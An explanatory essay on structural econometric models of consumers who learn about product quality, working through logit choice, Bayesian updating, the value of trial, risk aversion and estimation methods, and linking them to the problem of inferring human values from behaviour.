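# Structural econometrics of consumers who learn, and its lessons for inferring human values

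## Why choices made while learning can mislead about preferences

In the structural econometrics of consumer learning, economics and marketing researchers use purchases people made while still learning about the products to estimate what those people want. A household that has bought one detergent for years may like it best, or may never have discovered how good the others are, and its purchases look much the same either way. To tell the two apart, researchers build a mathematical model of what the shopper likes, what the shopper believes and how experience changes those beliefs, then look for the version that best accounts for the purchases. *Learning Models* (Ching, Erdem and Keane, 2013) lists applications beyond groceries, including prescription drugs, insurance, childcare, fishing locations and medical procedures.

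### From choices to preferences

Economists call inferring preferences from choices *revealed preference*. If a shopper takes an apple when they could have had a pear, economists infer that the shopper preferred the apple. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, recounts that when Paul Samuelson started the programme in 1938, he wanted to rid economics of *utility*, the number economists attach to an option to express how much a person values it, because most economists thought nobody could measure it. But Hendrik Houthakker showed in 1950 that a shopper whose choices are consistent enough behaves as if maximising some utility function, and Sydney Afriat showed in 1967 how to construct such a function from a finite list of choices. These results gave economists better tools for estimating the utility Samuelson had hoped to remove. Economists now fit a utility function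 to observed choices and use it to predict other choices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most of them never followed Samuelson in defining preference as choice.

One reason choices can mislead about preferences is that they depend on what the chooser believes as well as on what the chooser wants. Beck borrows an example about Sam, who swallows a spoonful of wasabi after mistaking it for avocado. Anyone who concludes that Sam enjoys wasabi by the spoonful will be bad at predicting what Sam eats next. Beck notes that models of consumer choice usually avoid this problem by assuming that shoppers have all the relevant information, so their beliefs are correct.

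Real purchases are also less regular than the theory. The same household buys one brand on Monday and another on Friday at the same prices. Daniel McFadden, who shared the 2000 Nobel prize in economics, found a practical way to handle this in the early 1970s. Looking back in ACCESS Magazine, McFadden credited earlier work by Thurstone, Marschak and Luce. In the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), the model starts by splitting utility in two. One part, V, depends on things the analyst can see, such as price or travel time. The other part reflects quirks of the person that the analyst cannot see and so treats as random. Hence the name *random utility*. If the unseen parts are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve that makes the algebra easy), the probability of choosing A over B is the *logit*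 formula:

P(A) = exp(λV(A)) / [exp(λV(A)) + exp(λV(B))]

With more options, the denominator has a term for each. The choice precision λ measures how sharply choice probabilities respond to differences in value. At λ = 0 every option is equally likely, and as λ grows without limit the probability of choosing the best option approaches 1. Rawat and Rust (2026) point out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that machine-learning researchers use the same formula and call it softmax.

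Rearranging the formula gives ln[P(A)/P(B)] = λ[V(A) − V(B)], so an analyst who sees how often people pick A over B can work out how much better they think A is. The analyst can infer only the difference between the utilities because, as Heiss observes in an article on logit models, adding a constant to every utility leaves the probabilities unchanged. Heiss also notes that the scale of utility is arbitrary, so the analyst has to fix it by convention, here by setting λ = 1.

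In McFadden's approach, the chooser always takes the option with the highest total utility, and the randomness comes from what the analyst does not know. An older psychological approach treated the choices themselves as random. The standard version of McFadden's approach assumes that the chooser knows everything relevant. Ching and colleagues say that, with few exceptions, work in this tradition has kept that assumption through twenty years of other refinements.

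### A shopper who has never tried brand B

The assumption fits badly with *experience goods*, products whose quality a buyer can judge only by using them, and one use may not be enough. Ching, Erdem and Keane (2015), in *Empirical Models of Learning Dynamics*, give the example of a diaper that works on some days and leaks on others, depending on how much milk the baby drank.

Now suppose two brands sell at the same price. Shoppers know brand A well, and it is worth 1 to them. Brand B is new and untried. It is actually worth 2 to them, but they expect it to be worth only 0.5. Let λ = 1, and assume for now that shoppers act on today's expected value, ignoring risk and anything a trial purchase might teach them.

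The choice depends on the believed value of B. Putting 1 and 0.5 into the formula gives 1/(1 + e^−0.5), or 0.62, so the uninformed shopper buys A 62% of the time. An analyst who assumes that shoppers know both products takes the log of the odds, ln(0.62/0.38), gets about 0.5, and reports that A is better than B by 0.5. In fact B is better than A by 1. The estimate has the wrong sign and is off by 1.5, the size of the shopper's mistake about B. Once informed, the same shopper buys B 73% of the time, with no change of taste.

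A larger sample of uninformed shoppers would give the analyst the same estimate of 0.5, with a smaller margin of error. The analyst would not notice the mistake from the model's fit either, because a full-information model with A ahead by 0.5 reproduces the 62% perfectly. Including some experienced shoppers changes the estimate but does not correct it. If half of all shoppers know B and half do not, B's overall share is 55%, and the analyst concludes that B is better by about 0.2, which has the right sign but is only about a fifth of the true difference.

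*Household panel data*, which follow the same households' purchases over time, could show B's share climbing from 38% towards 73% as people try it, which a single snapshot cannot. But habit or changing tastes might also cause such a climb. Past purchases can also affect present ones without any learning. *Measuring the Implications of Sales and Consumer Inventory Behavior* (Hendel and Nevo, 2005) used two years of supermarket scanner records from a panel of households to study stockpiling during sales, which can distort estimates of how buyers respond to lasting price changes.

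Anyone inferring human values from behaviour faces the same problem, because people act on beliefs about jobs, medical treatments or political parties that may be wrong or still changing. Machine-learning researchers who use inverse reinforcement learning to recover a person's goals from observed behaviour can start from the same assumption as the mistaken analyst. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), for example, describes the data as decisions by "someone who knew what they were doing".

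### Structural and descriptive models

Economists model preferences, rather than only predicting purchases, so that they can predict behaviour under conditions nobody has yet observed. A *structural* model does this with parameters that describe preferences, beliefs and constraints. A *descriptive* (or *reduced-form*) model relates the chance of buying B to prices, advertising and past purchases, and makes no claim about why people buy.

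Rawat and Rust illustrate the difference with Danish car taxes. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the world's highest rates, so its past data offer little variation with which to estimate the effect of a cut using a descriptive model. Gillingham and colleagues instead estimated drivers' preferences under the high tax and used them to simulate other taxes. They found that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on petrol would leave most Danes better off, increase total revenue from cars and reduce emissions. These predictions are only as reliable as the model used to make them, but a descriptive model could hardly have produced them.

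Tülin Erdem and Michael Keane made the same case for marketing in *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (1996), arguing that the parameters of a descriptive model can depend on what the firm is doing. Shoppers who see constant discounts may respond to a price cut differently from shoppers who rarely see one, so a firm that uses such a model to plan a new pricing policy can make the model inaccurate by adopting that policy.

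A structural model can still mislead if its assumption about beliefs is wrong, as it was for the analyst who put A ahead by 0.5. Suppose the maker of B now considers posting a free box to every household. The full-information model predicts that B's share will stay at 38%, because it assumes shoppers already know B. If the box is enough to inform people fully, the share will rise to 73%. A descriptive model that predicts purchases of B from earlier purchases of B may do no better, because it doesn't account for free boxes.

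### Four ways in which learning models differ

Learning models drop the assumption that the shopper knows the products. Ching and colleagues classify these models along four dimensions, and a change in any one dimension changes what the 62% means.

The shopper in the example is *myopic* and buys whatever looks best today. A *forward-looking* shopper also counts the gain from trial, which is the expected future benefit of the information from buying B. If that gain were worth 0.5, it would cancel B's apparent disadvantage, and the shopper would buy each brand half the time.

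Risk aversion has the opposite effect. A risk-neutral shopper cares only about expected quality, while a risk-averse one values an unfamiliar brand less because its quality is uncertain. If this lowered B's value by another 0.3, A's share would rise from 62% to 69%. In this account, brand loyalty is partly caution, with people paying extra for a product they know. A shopper who ignores both risk and the future can therefore look just like one who considers both, if the two effects cancel out. Ching and colleagues accept that raw patterns in the data cannot show how large each effect is, and that any answer depends on the model the analyst has assumed.

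Models also differ in where consumers get their information. In the simplest models, people learn only by using the product. Others add advertising, friends, salespeople, reviews or the price itself, and some let shoppers search for information as well as wait for it to arrive. Which sources a model includes matters because purchase records don't capture conversations, so someone who bought B after a neighbour praised it looks the same in the data as someone who liked B all along.

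Finally, the analyst must choose an updating rule. Most models assume the shopper is Bayesian, which means weighing old and new information by how reliable each is. Real people may overreact to the latest experience, discount it, or forget what they learned long ago. After one bad box, a Bayesian who knows that boxes vary thinks a little less of B. Someone who overreacts may never buy B again, and an analyst who assumed Bayesian updating could mistake that for a lasting dislike.

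### Where the models came from

The first applications were to jobs. Boyan Jovanovic (1979) assumed that neither a worker nor an employer knows at the start how good the match is, and that output gradually reveals it. Miller (1984) extended the idea to several occupations and showed that the young and inexperienced do best to gravitate towards jobs with a certain kind of risk, because they can keep a job that turns out well and leave one that does not. Miller then used panel data to test the assumption that people do not switch occupations, and rejected it. Inferring preferences from jobs therefore raises the same problem as inferring them from brands, since a young worker's first job may reflect what there was to learn from it more than any liking for the work.

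An early attempt in marketing, *A Multiattribute Model of Consumer Choice During Product Learning* (1985), tested a logit model of choice on people playing a grocery-store game. The results supported most of the model, but not its assumption that the weight people give each product attribute stays constant as they learn. If tastes shift while beliefs do, the two are much harder to separate.

Roberts and Urban studied this problem with a car maker in *New Consumer Durable Brand Choice* (1985), and published the work in 1988 as *Modeling Multiattribute Utility, Risk, and Belief Dynamics*. In March 1983 they interviewed 336 people at a clinic for a redesigned luxury car. A third of the sample drove the existing model and the rest drove a pre-production version of the new one. Respondents then watched a video in which actors played owners of the car, using a script based on real drivers' comments.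 Some saw favourable owners and others saw critical ones. Ratings of the same car rose after the favourable video and fell after the critical one, which also made the car seem substantially riskier. This is a clear case of beliefs changing while the product stayed the same, though the researchers recorded stated chances of buying, not actual sales. They forecast that the new model would outsell the old by about 25%. Management had wanted 75%, and launched the car with considerably more advertising.

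Consumers in Roberts and Urban's model dislike risk but do not look ahead. In 1988, Zvi Eckstein, Dan Horsky and Yoel Raban instead modeled consumers who look ahead, do not mind risk and learn only by trying the product. Nobody published another such model for several years. Ching and colleagues suspect this was because computers were slow and even these simple models were hard to estimate.

In a 1996 paper, Erdem and Keane put both features into one model, in which shoppers learn from use and advertising, and estimated it on Nielsen scanner data for detergent. They found that shoppers were risk-averse, which discouraged them from buying unfamiliar brands. Advertising had only a weak effect in the short run but a strong cumulative one. The learning model also fitted the data better than the usual descriptive formulas for the influence of past purchases. In their survey with Ching, Erdem and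 Keane call this a rare result, since structural models normally fit worse than flexible descriptive ones. The evidence that shoppers look ahead was less clear. The forward-looking version of the model fitted the detergent data better than the myopic one by the usual statistical tests, but both led to much the same estimates and marketing advice.

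## Modelling how beliefs form and how they drive choices

Erdem and Keane's 1996 model of detergent buyers combines a rule for how experience changes a household's beliefs with a rule for how beliefs and prices lead to a purchase. Most later learning models start from the same two rules. Under them, a shopper can choose a brand they think is worse over one they think is better.

### Learning from use

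Before trying brand B, the shopper has only a rough idea of its quality. The model represents this idea as a normal distribution, or bell curve, whose mean m₀ is the shopper's perceived quality of B and whose variance v₀ is the perception variance. According to Ching and colleagues, the maker's reputation and advertising before the launch can affect both. In the running example m₀ is 0.5, and from here on v₀ is 1. B's true quality of 2 is then 1.5 standard deviations above what the shopper expects, which would be moderately surprising.

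Each use of B gives the shopper a signal x, equal to B's true quality plus random noise with mean zero and variance σ². The noise arises because a detergent may remove most stains but not the one on today's shirt, and the same cereal tastes better on some mornings than others. Let σ² be 2, so that one signal is less precise than the shopper's prior belief about B's quality.

Bayes' rule combines the old belief with the new signal. For each possible quality q, it multiplies how likely the shopper thought q was by how likely the signal would be if q were true. With normal distributions the product is proportional to

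exp{−½[(q − m₀)²/v₀ + (x − q)²/σ²]}

Expanding the squares and collecting the terms in q gives another normal distribution. Its inverse variance is 1/v₀ + 1/σ², the sum of the inverse variances of the prior and the signal. Its mean is an average of m₀ and x, weighted by those inverse variances. Repeating the step for N signals with average x̄ gives the general formulas:

v = 1 / (1/v₀ + N/σ²)

m = v × (m₀/v₀ + N·x̄/σ²)

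In the example, the prior has an inverse variance of 1 and each box adds 0.5. After one box that performs at B's true level of 2, perception variance is 1/1.5, or 0.67, and perceived quality is (0.5 + 1)/1.5, or 1.0. The table continues the calculation for a shopper whose signals average 2. The last column applies the logit formula with λ = 1, for a shopper who ignores risk and the future.

| Signals about B | Perceived quality | Perception variance | Chance of buying B over A |
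|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 38% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 50% |
| 4 | 1.50 | 0.33 | 62% |
| 10 | 1.75 | 0.17 | 68% |

The shopper learns slowly and still underrates B by 0.25 after ten boxes. An analyst who assumed these shoppers were fully informed would put B ahead of A by 0.75, when the true gap is 1.

Researchers use normal distributions largely for convenience. Ching and colleagues say that few other plausible distributions would give such simple formulas. They add that researchers usually don't observe the signals, so it is unclear whether choices alone could reveal a more flexible distribution.

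### Why the order of signals drops out

In the formulas, perceived quality depends on the number of signals and their average, but not on when they arrived. Suppose three boxes of B score 0, 3 and 3. Perceived quality goes from 0.5 to 0.33, then 1.0, then 1.4. If the boxes score 3, 3 and 0 instead, it goes from 0.5 to 1.33, then 1.75, then 1.4. The first box gets a weight of one third when it arrives, the second a quarter and the third a fifth, but each new box also reduces the weight of the earlier ones, so all three end up with a fifth.

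This result depends on three assumptions: B's quality never changes, every box is equally noisy and the shopper forgets nothing. Real learners may violate the last assumption, among others, but together the assumptions greatly reduce computation, because the analyst can describe everything a household knows about a brand with two numbers instead of tracking its whole history. Ching and colleagues warn that giving extra weight to recent signals, or to first impressions, would make the model much harder to compute.

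Order can still affect how much a shopper learns. A shopper whose first box scores 0 thinks even less of B and may never buy the two good boxes.

### Advertisements, prices and other people's choices

Erdem and Keane treated the content of a television advertisement as another noisy reading of true quality, with its own variance σ_A². If the household has seen K advertisements with average content ā, the formulas each gain a term:

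v = 1 / (1/v₀ + N/σ² + K/σ_A²)

m = v × (m₀/v₀ + N·x̄/σ² + K·ā/σ_A²)

If σ_A² is 8, four advertisements that average 2 change the shopper's beliefs exactly as much as one box that scores 2. But noise in use is also part of the shopper's experience, since a bad box means dirty laundry, while noise in an advertisement affects only beliefs.

The formulas explain why advertising worked so slowly in the detergent estimates. The advertisements were noisy, and people already had fairly firm beliefs. Ching and colleagues describe a simulation in which the weekly chance of a household seeing an advertisement for Surf rose from 23% to 70%. Surf's market share hardly moved for about four months, but the effect was substantial after seven or eight. The effect was much larger for a hypothetical new brand with Surf's characteristics, because households had more to learn about it.

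Shoppers may also treat price as a signal of quality. Erdem, Keane and Sun (2008), in *A Dynamic Model of Brand Choice When Price and Advertising Signal Product Quality*, studied ketchup buyers who believe that better brands tend to cost more. The more these buyers suspect that a low price reflects a lower usual price rather than a temporary promotion, the lower they judge the brand's quality. The estimated model predicted that a permanent 10% price cut would raise Heinz's sales by 26%, compared with 32% if the cut did not affect perceived quality. An analyst who ignored this effect would attribute the smaller response entirely to how much shoppers care about price, when some of it comes from what they infer about quality.

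People can also learn from other people's choices. Ching and colleagues describe a model by Zhang (2010) of patients waiting for a kidney transplant, in which each patient offered a donated kidney gets a private, noisy impression of its quality. If the first patient declines it, the second can infer only that the first patient's impression fell below some cutoff, not by how much. The simple formulas for updating beliefs then no longer apply, and the researcher has to compute the updated belief numerically. A patient well down the list may refuse the kidney more because earlier patients declined it than because of their own impression.

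### The gain from trial

So far the shopper has learned about B only as a by-product of buying it. Ching, Erdem and Keane (2014), in *A Simple Method to Estimate the Roles of Learning, Inventories and Category Consideration*, describe myopic consumers as learning in this passive way. A forward-looking consumer also counts the gain from trial, G:

G = β × (expected value of later choices after buying B − expected value of later choices after buying A)

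Since A is already familiar, the shopper learns nothing by buying it again. A risk-neutral shopper facing equal prices buys B if B's perceived quality plus G exceeds A's quality.

The gain cannot be negative in this setting, because a shopper who learns something can always carry on as before. Ching and colleagues point out that the shopper may discover that B is better, and that a shopper who finds B worse still learns how much worse, and so how big a discount would make B worth buying.

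To calculate G, suppose a shopper cares only about expected quality, faces equal prices and has no random taste shocks. This shopper always buys the brand with the higher perceived quality unless there is something to learn. The shopper knows in advance that one box will cut the perception variance of B from 1 to 0.67, but cannot expect it to raise their opinion of B, because anyone who expected that should already think better of B. The shopper's forecast of their later opinion therefore still centres on 0.5. The variance of that forecast is the uncertainty the box will remove, 1 − 0.67 = 0.33, and its standard deviation is 0.577.

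The information is useful only if it changes what the shopper buys, which requires B's perceived quality to end up above 1. For that the box must score more than 2. The shopper gives this a probability of 0.193, and if it happens, B will look better than A by 0.319 on average. The trial is therefore worth 0.193 × 0.319, or about 0.062, in each later purchase. In general, if d is the amount by which the unfamiliar brand trails and s is the standard deviation of the forecast, the value per later purchase is

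s × [φ(d/s) − (d/s) × (1 − Φ(d/s))]

where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of a standard normal distribution.

Trying B today means giving up 0.5, the gap between A's quality and B's perceived quality. The information gained is worth 0.49 over eight later purchases and 0.56 over nine. So a shopper who does not discount the future tries B if at least nine purchases remain after the trial.

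Edwards, Fearnhead and Glazebrook (2016) describe the shortcut behind this calculation in *On the Identification and Mitigation of Weaknesses in the Knowledge Gradient Policy*. It treats the trial as the shopper's last chance to learn. Real shoppers could try B again after an inconclusive box. This possibility can only make the first trial more attractive, so a shopper who plans for it might try B with fewer than nine purchases left. Finding the exact number requires solving the whole many-period problem. The shortcut works less well for signals with a limited range, such as success or failure. Edwards and colleagues show that it gives a trial no value if no single result could change which option looks best, even when several trials might be worth having.

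The answer of nine also depends heavily on what the shopper believes. With a prior variance of 0.5 instead of 1, the shopper is surer that B is mediocre, and a trial is worthwhile only if about 65 purchases remain. If the prior variance stays at 1 but boxes are twice as noisy, with σ² = 4, a trial requires 17 remaining purchases. Discounting also discourages trial. On this calculation, even a shopper in the original example with endless purchases ahead would try B only if β were at least about 0.89.

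Now suppose an analyst sees the shopper buy B at the same price as A. The shopper has never used B and believes it is worse by 0.5, so the purchase suggests that the shopper is unsure about B and expects to make enough later purchases for learning its quality to matter. It doesn't show that the shopper likes B or believes it is better, although analysts would usually infer from such a purchase that the shopper likes B at least as much as A. This shopper would have bought B even if it were really worth nothing.

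*Consumer Learning and Evolution of Consumer Brand Preferences* (Che, Erdem and Öncü, 2016) studies diaper purchases by first-time parents, who enter the market knowing little about the brands. A standard learning model predicts a lot of brand switching early on and less once parents have found brands they like, but the purchase records showed no such decline. Che and colleagues therefore accounted for babies outgrowing their diapers. They found that parents learn something, but not everything, about a brand's larger sizes from using its small size, so moving up a size can make experimenting worthwhile again. They also let parents' sensitivity to price change over time, since parents who once switched brands to learn about them may later switch to save money.

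In their model, parents combine information from different sizes as Bayesians would, but people may do this more crudely. In *Boundedly Rational Meta-Learning in Sequential Consumer Choice*, Khosravi, Kleiman-Weiner and Yoganarasimhan (2026) had participants choose among fictitious airlines on a series of routes. They found that participants carried what they had learned about an airline to the next route, but only in a coarse form.

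### Risk aversion and loyalty

To allow for risk aversion, Erdem and Keane made utility a quadratic function of experienced quality x:

U = w(x − r·x²) − w_P·P + e

Here w is the weight on quality, P is the price, w_P is the weight on price and e is the random taste shock from the logit model. The parameter r measures risk aversion. When r is positive, a box that is better than expected adds less utility than a box that is worse than expected by the same amount takes away.

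When choosing, the shopper doesn't yet know x. Its expected value is perceived quality m, and its variance is v + σ², because the shopper is unsure both about B's true quality and about how this particular box will perform. The average of a squared quantity equals its squared average plus its variance, so expected utility is

E[U] = w[m − r·m² − r(v + σ²)] − w_P·P + e

The sign convention for r differs between papers. Erdem and colleagues put a plus sign in front of r in their ketchup model, so a negative r means risk aversion in that paper.

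As Che and colleagues note, using a product reduces v but not σ². A parent can learn that a diaper leaks one night in five, but it will still leak that often. If all brands are equally variable, the σ² term is the same for each and cancels when the shopper compares them, leaving a penalty of w·r·v on the unfamiliar brand.

Let w and w_P both be 1 and r be 0.1. Leaving out the common σ² term, brand A is now worth 1 − 0.1, or 0.9. Suppose a friend's praise convinces the shopper that B's quality is probably about 1.1, without making the shopper any more certain. B is then worth 1.1 − 0.121 − 0.1, or 0.879, so a myopic shopper without taste shocks stays with A despite believing B is better. At equal prices, the shopper would switch only if B's perceived quality reached about 1.13.

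Ching and colleagues treat brand loyalty as a price premium for familiarity. If a shopper thinks both brands are equally good, the formula gives a premium of w·r·v/w_P, which is 0.1 here. The premium shrinks as the shopper learns about B, even if nothing they learn raises their opinion of it. An advertisement that only confirms what people already think can therefore help an unfamiliar brand by making shoppers less uncertain about it. Loyalty from familiarity is easy to mistake for preferring the brand itself, but a shopper who knew both brands equally well would have no reason to pay the premium.

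Quadratic utility peaks at a quality of 1/(2r), which is 5 in the example, and then falls, which implausibly implies that shoppers can like a detergent less because it is better. Erdem and Keane restricted their estimates so that every brand stayed on the rising part of the curve. In their later survey, Ching and colleagues use constant absolute risk aversion utility, which has no peak. Shoppers then compare brands as if quality were m − (r/2)(v + σ²), so uncertainty still counts against B but more perceived quality always helps.

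For a shopper who looks ahead, this penalty on perception variance works against the gain from trial. If the original shopper, who expects B to be worth 0.5, has quadratic utility with r = 0.1, the expected loss from trying B rises slightly, from 0.5 to 0.525. The value of the trial in each later purchase falls by nearly half, from 0.062 to 0.034, partly because B would still be somewhat unfamiliar after one box. The shopper now needs at least sixteen later purchases instead of nine to justify the trial, so fairly mild risk aversion can prevent a good deal of experimenting. Ching and colleagues expect persistent brand loyalty in markets where risk aversion outweighs the gain from trial, and frequent switching where the gain from trial is stronger.

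### How identical shoppers come to differ

Most choice models account for differences between households by giving each household its own fixed tastes. A learning model can produce these differences without assuming that their tastes differ. Ching and colleagues find this appealing because it seems unlikely that anyone is born preferring a particular brand.

Two hypothetical risk-neutral households have the same tastes, the same starting belief that B is worth 0.5, and twelve purchases left after the next one. Both try B, because twelve is more than the nine later purchases needed to justify a trial. One gets a lucky box that scores 3.41, a standard deviation above B's true quality, and the other gets an unlucky box that scores 0.59. Perceived quality rises to 1.47 in the lucky household but only to 0.53 in the unlucky one. The lucky household keeps buying B. In a second trial, the unlucky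 household would give up 0.47 in expected quality and, by the same shortcut as before, gain only 0.025 in each later purchase. It would need nineteen more purchases to make up the loss and has fewer than that, so it goes back to A.

More experience with B would bring the two households' beliefs closer together, but they may never get it. If households like these had to keep using B, the typical spread in their perceptions of its quality would be 0.47 after one box, peak at 0.50 after two, and fall to 0.37 after ten and 0.14 after a hundred. The spread rises at first because the households start with identical beliefs, and what they learn from the early boxes mostly reflects luck. But in a real market, a household that has gone back to A gets no more boxes of B. Ching and colleagues add that people have less reason to try unfamiliar brands once they know some good ones, and that new brands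 and new consumers keep arriving.

Choice also tends to make false pessimism about a brand last longer than false optimism. A household that overrates a brand keeps buying it and soon discovers its mistake. One that underrates a brand stops buying it, so the low opinion can last for years unless an advertisement, a free sample or a friend changes it. A good product can therefore have many former customers who wrongly think it is poor.

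Suppose a thousand such households each try one box of B and then settle on whichever brand looks better. B's true quality happens to be 2, which is also the score a box needs for B to look as good as A, so about half the households settle on B and half return to A. An analyst who took these choices to reflect tastes would conclude that the households were evenly divided in their preferences, although every household would be better off with B.

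## Solving and estimating the model

To estimate a learning model, an analyst guesses the parameters, works out how households with those parameters would behave, calculates how probable that makes the purchases they made, and adjusts the guess. The estimate is the guess that makes the purchases most probable, hence the name *maximum likelihood*. The search may take thousands of rounds. Each round takes a lot of computation because the computer has to solve the hard planning problem of a household that looks ahead, and because the household's choices depend on signals that nobody recorded.

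*Training Neural Networks Embedded in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Oğuz and Bray, 2026) credits John Rust with the first estimator of this kind, in 1987. Rust studied how a superintendent decided when to replace bus engines. That decision depends on each bus's mileage, which the analyst can look up, but a household's opinion of a detergent isn't recorded anywhere. As a result, several of the fastest methods economists have since built for problems like Rust's need extra data to work on models of learning.

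### Working backwards from the last purchase

Economists solve the household's planning problem by *dynamic programming*. They start by listing the *state variables*, the numbers that summarize everything in the past that matters for the next choice. With normal distributions and Bayesian updating, these are the perceived quality m and perception variance v of each brand. In the running example, the shopper already knows A, so only B's m and v matter.

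The value of buying brand j is then

V_j = expected utility of j now + β × expected value of the next state after buying j

The second term is hard to compute because the value of the next state depends on the state after that, and so on. Ching and colleagues explain that the analyst usually assumes a final purchase, beyond which the household makes no plans, and works backwards from it.

A risk-neutral shopper faces equal prices, and λ and β both equal 1. At the final purchase, new information has no use, so the shopper considers only that day's utility. Before the shopper knows that day's taste shocks, the better of the two options is worth ln(e¹ + e^m) on average, plus a constant that never affects the choice. For a perceived quality m of 0.5, the logarithm is 1.474.

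At the second-to-last purchase, a shopper who buys A will still think B is worth 0.5 at the final one, so the future is worth 1.474. A shopper who buys B may revise its perceived quality, m, up or down. The shopper's forecast of m has mean 0.5 and variance 0.33, and averaging ln(e¹ + e^m) over that forecast gives a future worth 1.512. The gain from trying B is therefore 0.038, which raises the chance of buying it from 37.8% to 38.6%.

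One purchase earlier still, the gain is 0.069 and the chance of buying B is 39.4%. The gain is a little less than twice 0.038 because a shopper who buys A now can still try B next time. To calculate the gain, the analyst needs the value of the next purchase at every belief that a box of B might produce, and each of those values depends on the values for the purchase after that. The computer therefore fills in a table of values for the final purchase, uses it to fill in the table for the purchase before, and continues back to the first.

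Once the tables are complete, the analyst puts each V into the same logit formula as before to get the choice probabilities. The model is an ordinary logit except that each V includes a future term, which the analyst looks up in the tables. The final purchase is artificial, so analysts place it well past the end of the data. If it were too close, households would seem to have little reason to experiment.

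In Erdem and Keane's model, detergent buyers might use a brand, see advertisements for any of the brands and face new prices from one week to the next, so the computer had to average over all of these possibilities. To reduce the computation, Erdem and Keane assumed that each brand's price varies randomly around its own mean, and that once the mean is known, this week's price doesn't help predict next week's. Without that assumption, each brand's current price would have been another state variable.

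### Averaging over signals nobody recorded

Suppose a myopic household buys B, then A, then A again. The first purchase has a probability of 38%. The probability of the next two depends on how the box of B performed, which the analyst doesn't know. If it scored 0.59, the perceived quality of B is now 0.53, and the chance of two purchases of A in a row is 38%. If it scored 2, the chance is 25%, and if it scored 3.41, only 15%. The analyst has to average these chances over every score the box could have had, weighting each by how likely it is. The average is about 26%, so the full record has a probability of about 10%.

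The average has to cover the whole record at once, because the same box of B affects both of the last two purchases. A household that bought A on the first of these probably had a bad box of B, and so is more likely to buy A again. The chance that both purchases are A is therefore higher than the 25% we would get by multiplying their separate 50% chances.

The likelihood gets harder to compute as a household receives more signals that the researcher cannot see. For a household that has used ten boxes and seen forty advertisements, it is an average over fifty such signals. Ching and colleagues note that this problem arises even if consumers are myopic. Hitsch (2013), in *Single Agent Dynamics*, uses the Bayesian learning model to teach graduate students how to estimate models with unobserved state variables.

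Erdem and Keane used *simulated maximum likelihood*. The computer draws a set of signals for a household from the distributions in the model and calculates how probable the household's actual purchases would be given those signals. It repeats this many times and averages the probabilities. Keane (2013), in *Panel Data Discrete Choice Models of Consumer Demand*, points out that the variance of the resulting error is proportional to 1/D for D draws, regardless of how many dimensions the average is taken over. A method that spaced points evenly along each dimension would need exponentially more points as the number of dimensions grew.

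The computer simulates only the signals and takes the purchases from the data. If it simulated purchases too and counted how often a simulated household matched a real one, it would almost never find a match, because seven brands and the option of buying nothing allow about 10^46 possible purchase records over 51 weeks.

Simulation adds noise, and the logarithm of a noisy probability is too low on average, so too few draws can bias the estimates. Keane also warns against taking new draws for each guess at the parameters, because the likelihood would then change for reasons unrelated to the guess, and the changes would not show which direction to search in. The usual solution is to draw standard normal numbers once and rescale them whenever the parameters change.

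Imai, Jain and Ching (2009) offer a Bayesian alternative. The analyst starts with a prior about the model's parameters, and the computer moves among possible parameter values, spending more time on those that explain the data better. Normally it would have to solve the household's planning problem in full at every step. In their method, it improves its solution only once per step and reuses results from earlier steps with similar parameters, so the solution and the estimates improve together. They prove that under standard conditions the results converge to the correct posterior for the parameters from any starting point, though the proof doesn't establish how many steps a particular application will need.

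This method can handle unseen beliefs because the computer can draw the missing signals along with the parameters. It can also handle tastes that vary continuously across households. Ching and colleagues report that Matthew Osborne adapted it for this purpose in a 2011 study of forward-looking detergent buyers. Solving the planning problem exactly for each household would have been impossible, and another team that wanted to allow such variation had to assume that people were myopic.

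### A hundred trillion states

In the running example, the table of values has two dimensions. Erdem and Keane's model has 14 state variables, a perceived quality and a perception variance for each of seven brands. A table with ten grid points for each variable would have 10^14 entries. A computer filling in a million entries a second would need three years to complete it for a single week and a single guess at the parameters. Storing it would take about 800 terabytes.

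Richard Bellman, who developed dynamic programming, called this the *curse of dimensionality*. Rawat and Rust cite a 1989 proof that for problems with continuous states and continuous choices, no algorithm can avoid exponential growth in the worst case. They add that problems with a special structure, such as a choice among a few options, may be easier. The practical methods all either use such structure or give an approximate answer.

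Erdem and Keane used an approximation that Keane and Kenneth Wolpin had published in 1994. For each period, the computer picks a random sample of states and calculates the value of each by simulation. It then regresses these values on features of the states and uses the regression to predict the value of any other state. The method works even though the analyst can't see the household's beliefs, because it solves only the household's problem and the analyst can average over signals afterwards.

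Predicting some values instead of calculating them introduces error, which can build up as the computer works backwards. In *Revisiting the solution of dynamic discrete choice models*, Britton and Waltmann (2021) measured this error in Keane and Wolpin's own model of career choice, where people choose among two kinds of job, school and staying at home over 40 periods. That model is small enough to solve in full, with 163,409 values to calculate. When the computer calculated at most 500 values per period and predicted the rest, simulated people made the same choices as under the full solution roughly 90% to 98% of the time.

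The method was less reliable when people differed from the start, for instance because some earned more in white-collar jobs. In such models, one option may be best for nearly everyone in a given period, so the features the regression uses barely vary and its predictions can be very inaccurate. When this happens, Britton and Waltmann replace the regression with a simpler approximation. They also spread the simulation draws more evenly and concentrate the calculations on states that people in the data reach.

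These changes made a policy prediction much more accurate. In data simulated from the career model, a $500 tuition subsidy added 1.46 years of schooling on average. With 250 values per period, the original method's estimates of this effect averaged 1.06 years, with a standard deviation of 0.46. The improved method's estimates averaged 1.53 years, with a standard deviation of 0.05, almost exactly the same as the full solution's. But the states in this model are years of schooling and work experience, which the analyst can observe. In a learning model, the states include households' beliefs, which purchase records do not show, so the analyst would need another way to choose which states to concentrate on.

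*Index rules* shrink the problem much further by treating each brand separately. The computer scores each brand using its perceived quality and perception variance, with a bonus for what the shopper could still learn about it, and the shopper buys the brand with the highest score. Seven tables of 100 entries replace one table of 10^14. John Gittins and David Jones showed in the 1970s that a rule like this can be optimal, but only under restrictive conditions. One is that beliefs about a brand change only when the shopper buys it, which rules out learning from advertisements. Zvi Eckstein and colleagues used the Gittins approach in their 1988 learning model but, as Ching and colleagues note, had to assume risk-neutral consumers.

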